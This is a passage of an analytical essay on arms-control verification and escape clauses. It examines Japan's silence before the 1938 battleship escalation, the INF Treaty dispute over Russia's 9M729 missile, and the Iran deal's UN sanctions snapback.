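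The Americans had the opposite interest, because their navy wanted larger ships, but some were equally doubtful. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the 1936 conference, thought the United States could not certify that Japan had authorised or built such ships. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that he preferred Article 26. The navy preferred Article 25, which would lift the limits on size and guns for the rest of the treaty's life. The United States could easily justify using Article 26, but it would not give the navy the ships it wanted.

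Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, shared Davis's doubts. On 8 March Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that the trigger had occurred, but argued that Japan's refusal to give information was itself affecting American security. A few days later he still thought Article 26 legally safer but agreed to use Article 25 if the others did. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed explaining the decision by saying that Japan's refusal left the treaty powers no alternative but to accept the reports that it was building oversized battleships.

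Hull's wording relied on Japan's refusal, which nobody disputed, instead of Japan's construction, which the powers could not prove. Article 25 did not provide for this. The drafters could have written it in, since Article 4 already treated a failure to agree as a trigger. Britain's note of 5 February in effect added such a rule afterwards, with a 15-day deadline. Japan had never accepted that rule, but it had no rights under the treaty to lose. Only the other signatories could have objected, and they went along with it.

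Britain and the United States gave formal notice at the end of March. *The Times* pointed out, in Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*, that Japan could still stop the process, because an assurance during the next three months might make larger ships unnecessary. The Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938) reported on 7 April that Japan did not intend to reply.

### Was the refusal good evidence?

The British inference resembles Milgrom's argument that a buyer should read a seller's silence as bad news. Grew had made a similar point about Japan in 1936. If the Japanese navy meant to keep to 14-inch guns, he wrote, it was obviously in its interest to let the American navy know in time. If Japan kept to the limits but stayed silent, it would provoke other countries into building larger ships for no reason.

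As with any silence, how much the refusal proved depends on how likely such a Japan was to refuse anyway. Japan had several possible reasons to refuse whatever it was building, and it stated most of them:

- **Principle.** Japan held that exchanging information would not lead to fair disarmament without limits on the size of fleets. It had taken this position at the London conference, before anyone asked about particular ships.
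- **Unequal obligations.** It objected that the request implied it was violating treaties it had never signed.
- **Security.** It said that its forces were small compared with those of Britain and the United States and that it could not afford to disclose its plans.
- **Freedom to change its plans.** A Mr Noda, whom the Evening Star's *Japan's Naval Policy* (1938) quotes from Tokyo, said that giving the information would bind Japan to limits on its ships, while withholding it would give others a pretext to expand.

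Japan may also have refused out of pride. Grew had warned that the Japanese government was politically weak and could not appear to yield to foreign pressure over its navy. The three powers then sent notes that carried a public threat, and Japanese naval circles called this an affront and said it had hardened the more moderate officers. Asking in this way made Japan more likely to refuse even if it had no battleships to hide, so its refusal was weaker evidence that it did.

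One of Japan's stated reasons for secrecy, however, suggests that it was building ships over the size limit more than that it was not. Noda said that countries with smaller resources needed greater secrecy because they had more need of "special classes of warships". A navy that cannot match its rivals in numbers may want individually better ships, which the size limit was meant to prevent. In 1936, the attachés had suggested this motive for a 50,000-ton battleship.

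The private discussions that followed are also more informative than the public refusal. Shortly before the meeting on 1 March, the Japanese ambassador in London asked the Foreign Office what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The British answered that Japan must say it had not built, was not building and did not presently intend to build ships outside the limits while the treaty lasted. It must also give its maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and warn the others before changing course. Britain saw no objection to giving Japan similar information and did not insist on publishing the figures. These terms were much less humiliating for Japan and somewhat less unequal, but Japan gave no assurance. It may have doubted that one would change much, because the British also thought it probably desirable to begin escalation without delay and talk during the three months.

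None of these terms provided for inspection. If Japan was building oversized ships, it could therefore have given a false assurance, and the other governments would have had to accept it or explain why they did not. The theory of unverified reports suggests that Japan should have lied, because a lie might have kept foreign battleships at 35,000 tons for longer. The notes contain no explanation of why it refused instead. It may have feared exposure when the ships appeared, or it may have objected to answering foreign governments. The method worked only because Japan was unwilling to lie. A government with fewer scruples, or more interest in preserving the treaty, would have defeated it by giving a false assurance.

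### What Japan was building

The trigger had already occurred. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before the request, and laid down her sister ship *Musashi* in March 1938. Each had a standard displacement of roughly 62,000 to 64,000 tons, depending on the account, and carried nine 18.1-inch guns.

| Limit, estimate or ship | Tons | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|
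| Treaty limit from April 1937 | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| Attachés in Tokyo, December 1936 | Up to 50,000 | 16 inches or larger |
| Officials in Washington, February 1938 | 43,000 | Not stated |
| Press report, February 1938 | 46,000 | Not stated |
| New limit, June 1938 | 45,000 | 16 inches |
| *Yamato* class | 62,000–64,000 | 18.1 inches |

The 1938 estimates were a quarter to a third too low. The attachés' earlier figure was closer, but still about a fifth too low. The British report of 18-inch gun tests was very nearly right, and the Evening Post's *Reply to Japan* (1939) reports that similar rumours about the guns were circulating again in March 1939. Japan officially described the guns as 16-inch, and American intelligence had their calibre wrong for most of the war.

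The treaty powers could take the refusal as a sign that Japan was over the limit, but they could not tell from it by how much. They therefore concluded correctly that Japan had exceeded the limit, but chose a new one at least 17,000 tons below the size of the two Japanese battleships. This mattered less than naval planners would have expected, because American carrier aircraft sank both ships.

Refusal is not a reliable test of whether a state is hiding weapons, even though the guess about Japan was correct. The same reasoning would have given the wrong answer about Iraq, which obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s after suspending its banned weapons programmes.

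### What the graduated release preserved

In mid-March 1938, Hull said the United States had "no intention whatsoever" of accepting a new upper limit on the size or guns of its battleships while the treaty lasted. Without the required consultation, the limit on battleships would probably have disappeared.

Britain and France used the three months to argue for a higher limit. At the first meeting, on 12 April, the French said that having no limit would encourage the continental navies to build larger ships. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the British argued any reasonable limit, even a high one, would be better than none. Britain had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union and needed a figure to give them.

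On 3 May Hull agreed to a limit of 45,000 tons, the lowest he would accept, and to keep the 16-inch limit on guns. When the British pressed for less, Hull answered that the choice was between those terms and no limits for any power. He added that the United States had agreed to set a limit largely because of the British arguments. This is unusually direct evidence that a duty to consult changed what a state did. However, the United States gave up little, since it had chosen the figure after studying its own needs.

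The three powers signed the new limit on 30 June, and Britain and Germany signed a similar protocol the same day. According to Hansard, Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted. Britain would stay at 40,000 for the time being and hoped the other European navies would do the same. France meant to stay at 35,000 as long as no European country except Britain exceeded that, according to Papers Past's *New Battleships*. All the signatories were now free to build larger ships because of Japan, but the European powers still had reason to restrain each other.

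The release changed only the battleship limit and left the rest of the treaty in place, including the limits on aircraft carriers, cruisers and submarines. Davis had wanted to lift the limits only for the types of ship the United States would build, while the American navy had wanted to lift them for all types. Even a party that used Article 25 still had to send the others a ship's particulars before laying the keel, although it no longer had to wait four months after doing so.

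The release also did not require anyone to build larger ships. In August 1938, according to a report in Papers Past, the American press expected President Roosevelt to approve 45,000-ton battleships if he was satisfied that Japan was exceeding the limits. The United States had left the old limit without settling whether Japan was exceeding it, and Roosevelt was apparently still considering that question when he had to decide whether to build larger ships.

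Waiting three months did little harm because battleships took years to build. The delay was about a sixteenth of the time it took to build *Yamato*, which entered service in December 1941. If a rival's project took only a few months, a state that waited as long could find it already finished. The new limit had little time to work, because Article 24 allowed any party at war to suspend its obligations if its defence required it, and Britain and France went to war in September 1939.

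## The missile dispute that ended the INF Treaty

In 1938 the naval powers had to infer from Japan's silence that it was building oversized battleships. The United States, by contrast, said it knew that Russia had broken the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but for years it kept most of its evidence secret.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). The countries' right to inspect each other's sites ended in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. Each side then had to rely on its national technical means (its own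 remote monitoring, such as satellites) and on spies.

The treaty gave no one the authority to settle disputes. It created a Special Verification Commission where the two sides could discuss compliance, but the commission could not rule against either side. Each side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Each side therefore decided for itself whether it could leave, and remained bound by default until the notice period ended.

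### An accusation without details

American officials raised their concerns with Russia in 2013 and made them public in July 2014. *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (Kristensen, 2014) reproduces the charge that Russia had broken its obligation "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range. The public charge did not name the missile or give the place and date of a test. Russia denied the charge and asked for specifics. In June 2015 its foreign ministry called the renewed accusation "completely false", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*.

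The lack of detail left an innocent explanation possible. The treaty let both countries test missiles from a fixed launcher on land if the missiles were meant for ships or aircraft, so the Americans might have mistaken a test of a naval missile for a violation. A report quoted by the Arms Control Association called this less likely, because American officials had repeatedly and specifically described the missile as ground-launched.

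In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, publicly explained how Russia had allegedly violated the treaty. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first fired the 9M729 missile from a fixed launcher to distances "well over 500 kilometers", then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. An observer who saw only the first test could mistake the missile for a naval one, and an observer who saw only the second could mistake it for a legal short-range one. To prove a violation, the United States had to show that both tests used the same missile, which is harder than detecting a launch. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this difficulty partly explains why the Obama administration never released a "smoking gun".

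Coats accused Russia of demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. Russia claimed in turn that Washington had invented the charge to gain insight into Russian missile technology, according to The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018). Neither suspicion can be dismissed. Russia's demand for details reveals little about its guilt, since it would have had reason to ask whether it had complied and needed to clear itself or had cheated and wanted to find the leak.

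| Date | What the United States made public | Russia's answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Russia had tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile | It had committed no violation |
| Late 2017 | The missile's Russian designation, 9M729 | The missile existed, but its range was legal |
| November 2018 | Russia had combined tests from fixed and mobile launchers | No test of such a missile had exceeded the limit |

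Coats says that Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its designation. The disclosures pushed Russia from a blanket denial towards claims that outsiders could compare with evidence, though they did not persuade it to admit a violation.

American officials said they had privately given Russia the names of the companies that built the missile and its launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. Washington may have kept these details from the public because it worried that publishing them would lead to demands for the intelligence behind them. It can't have been trying to hide them from Moscow, which already had them. The two governments also discussed the dispute in the Special Verification Commission in November 2016, but the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* says they made no progress.

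### Why a look at the missile could not settle its range

The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly, in its standard design, before its fuel ran out. A flight of more than 500 kilometres would therefore show that a missile was over the limit, but a shorter flight would not show that it complied, because the crew could have loaded less fuel or programmed the missile to come down early.

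An observer can learn even less from the outside of a missile. Suppose a cruise missile is half a metre wide and flies 3 kilometres on each litre of fuel. Making it half a metre longer would add about 100 litres of space. The missile could look the same whether its designers filled that space with fuel, which would add roughly 300 kilometres to its range, or with a bigger warhead, which would add no range and might reduce it slightly because of the extra weight.

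In January 2019, Russia offered to let American experts see the 9M729 missile. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, rejected the offer. "To see the missile does not confirm the distance that missile can travel," she said (The Washington Times, 2019). She also complained that Russia would not allow a proper inspection, according to Reuters' *U.S. Rejects Russian Offer to Save INF Missile Treaty* (2019).

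On 23 January Russia presented the 9M729 missile system at a military theme park outside Moscow. SpaceWar reports that just over 20 foreign military officials attended, none of them from a NATO country. They saw a container and a launcher for four missiles, but not the missile. The Russian commander said the 9M729 could fly 480 kilometres, 10 kilometres less than the older 9M728, whose legality was undisputed. Pavel Podvig's *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) reports that the new missile was 0.53 metres longer, which Russia attributed to a larger warhead and a different guidance system. It also describes a diagram that showed almost the same engine, fuel tank and fuel system in both missiles.

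TWZ's *Russia shows off parts of its controversial cruise missile system* found it odd that Russia would build a longer missile that needed a larger launcher and had a shorter range. The design may have an innocent explanation, since a heavier warhead would reduce range somewhat and the new launcher carried four missiles instead of two. But the diagram was itself an unverified Russian claim. To check the diagram, inspectors would have had to open a missile, measure its fuel tank and learn how much fuel its engine burned. They would also have needed to choose the missile themselves, because Russia could have prepared a special one for them.

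Thompson said the next day that the Russians had offered "no new information" in the latest talks, according to Military Times' *With days to go before deadline nuclear treaty seems doomed* (2019), and she rejected the display as evidence of range. Podvig thought the display had some value because the commander had claimed there that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had flown less than the treaty's limit, with the obvious exception of intercontinental missiles. The United States' case depended on the 9M729 having flown farther than that at least once, so the two claims conflicted unless the Russian one left something out.

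Podvig looked for gaps in Russia's table of tests. The table did not include naval missiles, so a long flight by one of those might have been missing. The 9M729 might also have flown from somewhere else, but he ruled this out because Coats had placed the tests at the same site. Russia had shown the site's coordinates on a slide, and Podvig thought the United States had probably supplied them. He urged Washington to say plainly that the Russian claim about the tests was false, but predicted that it would not.

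His proposal would have sharpened the public disagreement while revealing little new American intelligence, since Coats had already described a long flight. It would not have shown outsiders who was right. The American account is more plausible, because Russia hid the missile's existence for years and changed its story when the United States published its name. But both facts are also consistent with ordinary military secrecy, and the evidence of the long flight remained largely classified.

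### Russia's counter-accusations

Russia in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty in three ways. Jacobson and Bradley (2015) describe a White House official's point-by-point response in *White House Defends Against Russian Counter-Assertions of INF Violation*.

| Russian charge | American reply |
|---|---|
| Target missiles used in missile-defence tests resembled banned intermediate-range missiles | The treaty allowed such booster rockets for research and testing, and the targets were not weapons |
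| Armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile | Drones return and fly again, whereas a cruise missile makes a one-way flight |
| Launchers at Aegis Ashore, the missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland, could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | The sites lacked the software and equipment to do so, and the United States had never tested them with a Tomahawk |

The dispute over targets and drones was mostly about what the treaty meant. Both governments could see the drones and knew roughly what they did. A court could have settled the disagreement without secret evidence, but the treaty did not provide one.

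In the Aegis Ashore dispute, as in the one over the 9M729, one government asked the other to trust a claim about the inside of a machine. The Aegis Ashore sites use the Mk-41, a launcher found on American warships that can hold many kinds of missile, including the Tomahawk. In the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*, a Pentagon official conceded that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", but said it lacked software, fire-control hardware and support equipment that the cruiser has. Russia could not see whether these were missing, or how quickly American crews could install them.

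The Nation's *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?* argues that Russia was right to raise the issue. It adds that the radar at the sites was too weak to defend against long-range missiles, which makes their stated purpose doubtful. But this argument concerns American motives, and weak radar does not show that the sites were offensive. A later American weapon better supports Russia's technical argument. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, explains that the US Army's Typhon system combines a variant of the Mk-41 with ground equipment and can fire Tomahawks from land. The launcher could therefore do what Russia feared once it had the right equipment, but this does not show that Aegis Ashore ever had that equipment.

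Russia responded to the American accusation with charges against the United States. As Arms Control Wonk (2014) pointed out at the time, an alleged American violation was no defence to a specific claim about a Russian missile. Russia had raised similar issues before, so it did not invent the charges for the occasion, but they helped it present the dispute as one in which both sides had complaints and neither had proof.

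### How the treaty ended

In October 2018, a month before Coats explained the evidence, President Donald Trump announced that he would end the treaty. The Arms Control Association says that neither government made a serious effort to save it after that. In early February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice that it would withdraw in six months unless Russia returned to compliance. Russia suspended its obligations a day later. Neither side then considered itself bound by the treaty's limits during the notice period, which was supposed to give both sides time under those limits.

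Russia demanded in February that the United States destroy the launcher in Romania, and the American mission to NATO replied that the United States was in "full compliance", according to RFE/RL. The United States was demanding that Russia destroy the 9M729. Meeting either demand would have ended that dispute without establishing who was right, because nobody would have needed to measure the range of a destroyed missile. But a government that believed it was complying would have had to destroy a weapon it considered legal.

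The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. NATO's members blamed Russia alone, and their *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) called it "not sustainable" for the United States to comply while Russia did not. Coats believed Russia had wanted the treaty to restrain the United States while Russia quietly built a force of banned missiles.

The United States may have had motives besides the fear of being the only side to hold back. Trump also complained that the treaty did not limit China, which had never signed it. Since the withdrawal clause left the decision to each party, the United States did not have to prove the Russian violation or show that it would have stayed if Russia had complied.

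### Persuading others without exposing the source

Governments that learn of a violation through intelligence commonly face the same problem as the United States. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. The details that would persuade a sceptical ally, such as an intercepted message linking two missile tests, may also reveal to the violator which of its communications was intercepted.

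Suppose, as an invented example, that convincing a sceptical ally is worth 10 units to the accuser. Publishing the evidence raises the chance of convincing it from 30% to 70%, an expected gain of 0.4 × 10 = 4. But publication also has a 50% chance of exposing a source worth 12, an expected loss of 6. The accuser therefore does better by withholding the evidence, even though the accusation is true and the evidence is good.

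Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that can receive intelligence in confidence, analyse it and act on it. In the example, suppose this organisation examines the evidence and announces only its conclusion. The ally finds this slightly less persuasive than the evidence itself, so the chance of convincing it is 60%, which gives an extra gain of 3. If the risk of exposure falls to 10%, the expected loss is 1.2, which is less than the gain, so sharing becomes worthwhile. The institution is useful here because it can keep a secret, whereas the usual advice is to make international institutions more open.

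Carnegie and Carson test the argument on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Using new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation, they find that states shared more intelligence after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The first result follows closely from their theory, but the second is harder to attribute to confidentiality alone, because the IAEA also strengthened its inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. A count of known cases also leaves out any facility that nobody has found.

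Secrecy also has drawbacks. Carnegie and Carson observe that a state that supplies intelligence to an organisation gains quiet influence over it by choosing what to supply. The accused state cannot easily challenge evidence it hasn't seen. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, acknowledges that sharing intelligence poses risks to both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors but considers it critical to effective verification.

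The INF Treaty had no body of this kind. Russia, the accused party, sat on the Special Verification Commission, so the United States could not show the commission anything without also showing Russia. The NATO allies partly filled the gap, because they could see American intelligence in confidence and had some of their own. Their support mattered politically, but as opponents of Russia they could not serve as neutral judges.

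Even a trusted inspectorate would have had a harder job than the IAEA has. If a government tips off the IAEA about a secret nuclear plant, inspectors can ask to visit, take samples and publish their own findings without mentioning the tip. A missile test from years earlier leaves much less to find. The inspectorate might have had to rely on the American evidence, and people would then have believed its verdict only as far as they trusted the inspectorate.

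Accusers may also stay quiet for a reason that confidentiality does not remove. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, argues that publicising violations can weaken a rule, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. The evidence comes from nuclear proliferation. The argument may apply less to a treaty between two countries, which has no other members to discourage, although Washington did have to consider how its European allies would react.

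### A moratorium that Russia could end by itself

Three days after the treaty ended, Russia replaced it with a conditional commitment. In *Statement by the President of the Russian Federation Vladimir Putin* (2019), Putin promised not to deploy land-based missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until the United States had deployed "US-made" ones there. A US deployment was therefore the releasing trigger, and Russia alone would decide whether it had occurred. Putin ordered the defence and foreign ministries and the foreign intelligence service to watch what the United States did.

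The statement set a separate condition for developing such missiles. Russia would begin a full-scale effort if it obtained "reliable information" that the United States had finished developing its own and started to produce them. A month later, after one American test, Putin said that Russia would "of course" make the missiles but would still not deploy them first, as RFE/RL's *Putin* (2019) reported. One test is well short of finished development and production, so Russia had dropped the weaker half of its promise after about a month.

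According to TASS, NATO rejected the offer in September 2019 as not credible because it ignored the 9M729s that Russia had already deployed. Liang cites a Wall Street Journal report from that year that the United States had told its allies of four battalions. If the American account of the missile's range was right, a matching promise by NATO would have left those battalions in place and kept the number of comparable American missiles in Europe at zero. If Russia's account was right, the battalions were irrelevant and the offer would have kept both sides at zero. The value of the moratorium, which was meant to replace the treaty, therefore depended on the missile's disputed range.

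NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, repeated the objection in December 2021. Reuters' *NATO denies Russia's allegations of deploying missiles* quotes him as saying "we had a ban and they violated that ban". He would take a new ban seriously only if Russia first destroyed its 9M729s in a way others could verify.

In October 2020, Putin proposed that NATO check for 9M729 missiles at Russian bases in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, while Russia checked the Aegis Ashore sites (Putin, 2020, *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation*). He also offered to keep the missile out of European Russia if NATO took reciprocal steps.

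This offer was cleverer than the 2019 display because inspectors would have had to check only whether the missile was present, not its range. But its scope was too narrow. *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, concludes that the offer would not have ensured the absence of Russian missiles of this range in Europe. Inspectors in Kaliningrad would not have learned whether there were missiles at bases elsewhere, and a missile on a truck can be moved a long way in a week.

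A Russian draft agreement of December 2021 changed the condition again. Liang quotes its proposal that neither country deploy the missiles abroad, or at home within range of the other's territory. This would have kept American missiles out of Europe while allowing Russia to keep missiles in its west that could reach European capitals but not the United States. The United States was still willing to discuss limits in January 2022, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

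### Moscow declares the condition gone

On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium "no longer exist" and that Russia was no longer bound. It cited American launchers sent to Europe and the Asia-Pacific since 2023. Liang identifies several of them:

- In September 2023 the US Navy took a containerised launcher, the Mk-70, to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise.
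- In April 2024 the US Army took Typhon to the Philippines, and Russia warned at the time that such deployments would end the moratorium.
- In July 2025 Typhon troops took part in exercises in Australia.

The United States had also announced in 2024 that it would station long-range weapons in Germany from time to time, and Putin had responded by threatening to abandon the moratorium, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025).

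Whether these events met the condition depends on what counts as deployment. An army might take a launcher home after an exercise or leave it there. A launcher that can fire Tomahawks might also arrive without any, and the navy had not yet test-fired a Tomahawk from the Mk-70. Russia's argument was stronger in Asia, where the army had repeatedly brought Typhon. In Europe, Russia's own statement described a situation "developing towards the de facto deployment" of American missiles, as quoted in TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*. Putin's 2019 promise applied to each region separately and lasted until missiles were deployed there. On that wording, Typhon in the Philippines could release Russia in Asia but not in Europe.

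No authoritative text prevented such changes, whereas a signed treaty would at least have given both countries the same wording to argue over. TASS summarised the old pledge as lasting while the United States refrained from deployment "in any part of the world". In February 2026 a Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, described it as a promise about American systems in Europe, according to Mail.ru's *МИД РФ заявил о готовности обсуждать с США вопрос размещения ракет*.

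Russia also had a new intermediate-range ballistic missile ready, the Oreshnik, which it had used against Ukraine in November 2024, while the moratorium was still in force. On 1 August 2025, three days before the foreign ministry's announcement, Putin said that serial production had begun. The timing suggests that Russia's own plans influenced its judgement of the condition, although it had been warning about American deployments for more than a year. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, said that his country would receive the missile in 2026. *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of articles from Arms Control Wonk, covers the dispute up to the Oreshnik in Belarus.

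The American plans for Germany were also unsettled. By July 2025 Washington was reviewing its agreement to send missiles there, and Germany had expressed interest in buying Typhon launchers. The moratorium's condition referred to "US-made" missiles, so it would also have covered Tomahawks under German command. Grushko said in February 2026 that Moscow was open to discussing the German deployment with the United States.

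Russia has now made the same kind of promise about its long-range nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said the following week that Russia would keep to the limits as long as it saw the United States doing so, according to AP's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026). Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020. Satellites can still count missile silos and bombers, but they can't count the warheads inside a missile. The United States could therefore exceed the warhead limit without Russia noticing, and Russia could accuse it of doing so without proof.

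## The Iran nuclear deal's snapback of sanctions

The Iran nuclear deal had neutral inspectors, which the INF Treaty lacked, but a single government could still trigger the penalty if it believed Iran had broken its promises. Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% (a bomb needs about 90%), to keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms, and to give IAEA inspectors much wider access. In return, the others would lift their nuclear-related sanctions in stages. On 20 July the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which set out how the Council's own sanctions would end and how they could return, a process diplomats call "snapback".

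### How the vote turns the veto round

Lifting the sanctions required evidence from a neutral body. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), they would end only when the IAEA reported that it had verified a list of Iranian actions, as it did in January 2016. Restoring them required only an accusation:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
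2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council adopts no such resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.
4. The accuser can stop the process before then by telling the Council that the issue no longer exists.

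A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). The veto normally protects an accused state that is friendly with a permanent member. Snapback reverses this effect because the Council votes on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so a veto brings them back.

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
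|---|---|---|
| The Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| If the resolution fails | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| A veto helps | The accused | The accuser |

Russia could therefore not veto the return of sanctions on Iran, while Britain, France or the United States could each restore them alone. Germany has no veto, so it would have needed one of those three to use its own, or at least seven members to withhold support from the resolution.

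A state can trigger snapback without proving that Iran broke the deal. The resolution does not define "significant" non-performance, set a standard of proof or require a finding by the IAEA. The Council only "expresses its intention" to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from the deal's Advisory Board, a panel that the parties to a dispute can set up. A permanent member could ignore an unfavourable opinion and veto a resolution to keep sanctions lifted. In effect the accuser decides, and by default sanctions stay lifted for 30 days and then return.

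Resolution 2231 also records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. A false alarm could therefore have ended both the sanctions relief and Iran's compliance. The drafters limited the damage to companies by providing that restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to earlier contracts consistent with the deal.

The resolution's provisions and the right to use snapback would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, unless someone had already completed the snapback process.

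### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Two years later his government tried to use the snapback anyway. It first asked the Council to extend expiring restrictions on arms sales to Iran, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it on 14 August 2020. Six days later the United States notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

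Few governments disputed that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits, which the IAEA had been reporting since July 2019. The disagreement was over whether the United States was still a "participant State". The United States argued that it was, because paragraph 10 of the resolution lists it as a participant and leaving the deal had not changed the text of that separate Council decision. Its opponents replied that a state that had announced the end of its participation could not be a participant. Russia also cited a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which held that a party that disowns its own obligations cannot keep the rights it derives from the same relationship.

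The American reading has some basis, since the resolution contains no rule for removing a state from its list of participants. But it would have let a government give up all its own obligations and still enforce Iran's. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, wrote to reject the notification. The drafters could have prevented the argument by stating what happens to a state that leaves the deal.

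Nobody had the authority to rule on the question, so the outcome depended on who would act on the notification. Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, said it could take no further action because the members disagreed. When the United States declared in September that the sanctions had returned, the UN Secretary-General did nothing to restore the machinery for enforcing them. In December the remaining participants in the deal stressed that Resolution 2231 was still "fully in force", according to a UN Security Council report on the resolution. The Biden administration withdrew the notification in February 2021. The procedure, which looked automatic on paper, needed a president to put forward a draft and officials to publish the sanctions lists, and in 2020 they declined to do so.

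### The European notification of 2025

Britain, France and Germany, which diplomats call the E3, had stayed in the deal. To complete the 30 days before the right expired, they had to notify the Council by about 17 September 2025. In July they offered to extend the deadline if Iran took certain steps, including a return to its obligations to the IAEA and to negotiations. On 28 August they gave notice, and they listed the alleged breaches in the E3's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2025):

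- **Stockpile.** The IAEA had reported 372.3 kilograms of enriched uranium in November 2019 and 8,413.3 in May 2025, against the limit of 300.
- **Enrichment level.** The 2025 figure included 408.6 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. The E3 called this more than nine "significant quantities", each of them an amount from which the IAEA cannot exclude that someone could make a nuclear explosive.
- **Forbidden work.** Iran had restarted enrichment at Fordow, its underground plant, and exceeded the limits on advanced centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and on heavy water.
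- **Inspections.** Iran had stopped the monitoring it accepted under the deal.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against it, according to the E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025), so it would have failed even without the veto. Requiring a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, rather than to impose them, still mattered, because Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to impose them whatever the majority wanted. In August, Security Council Report (2025), which follows the Council's work, noted that China and Russia had also drafted a resolution to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026. The Council did not adopt that either.

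The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, the evening of 27 September in New York. They froze Iranian assets abroad, restricted arms deals and penalised work on ballistic missiles, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). They also restored the Council's old demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, which is stricter than the limit Iran accepted in 2015.

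Iran may have made a concession under the threat of sanctions, before they returned. On 9 September, during the 30 days, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published the text of a later IAEA report, gives the date and says Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November. The agency never got into the enrichment plants under the agreement. The two sides had been talking before the notification, so the deadline may only have sped up the signing.

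### Iran's defence and the objections of Russia and China

Iran argued that others had broken the deal first and that the E3 had lost the right to complain. It did not base its defence on denying the figures, and it had itself announced in May 2019 that it would stop complying with part of the deal. In a letter, the Iranian government accused the E3 and the European Union of "chronic non-compliance". The Iranian Foreign Ministry says the Europeans promised to make up for the American withdrawal, failed to do so, and then imposed more sanctions.

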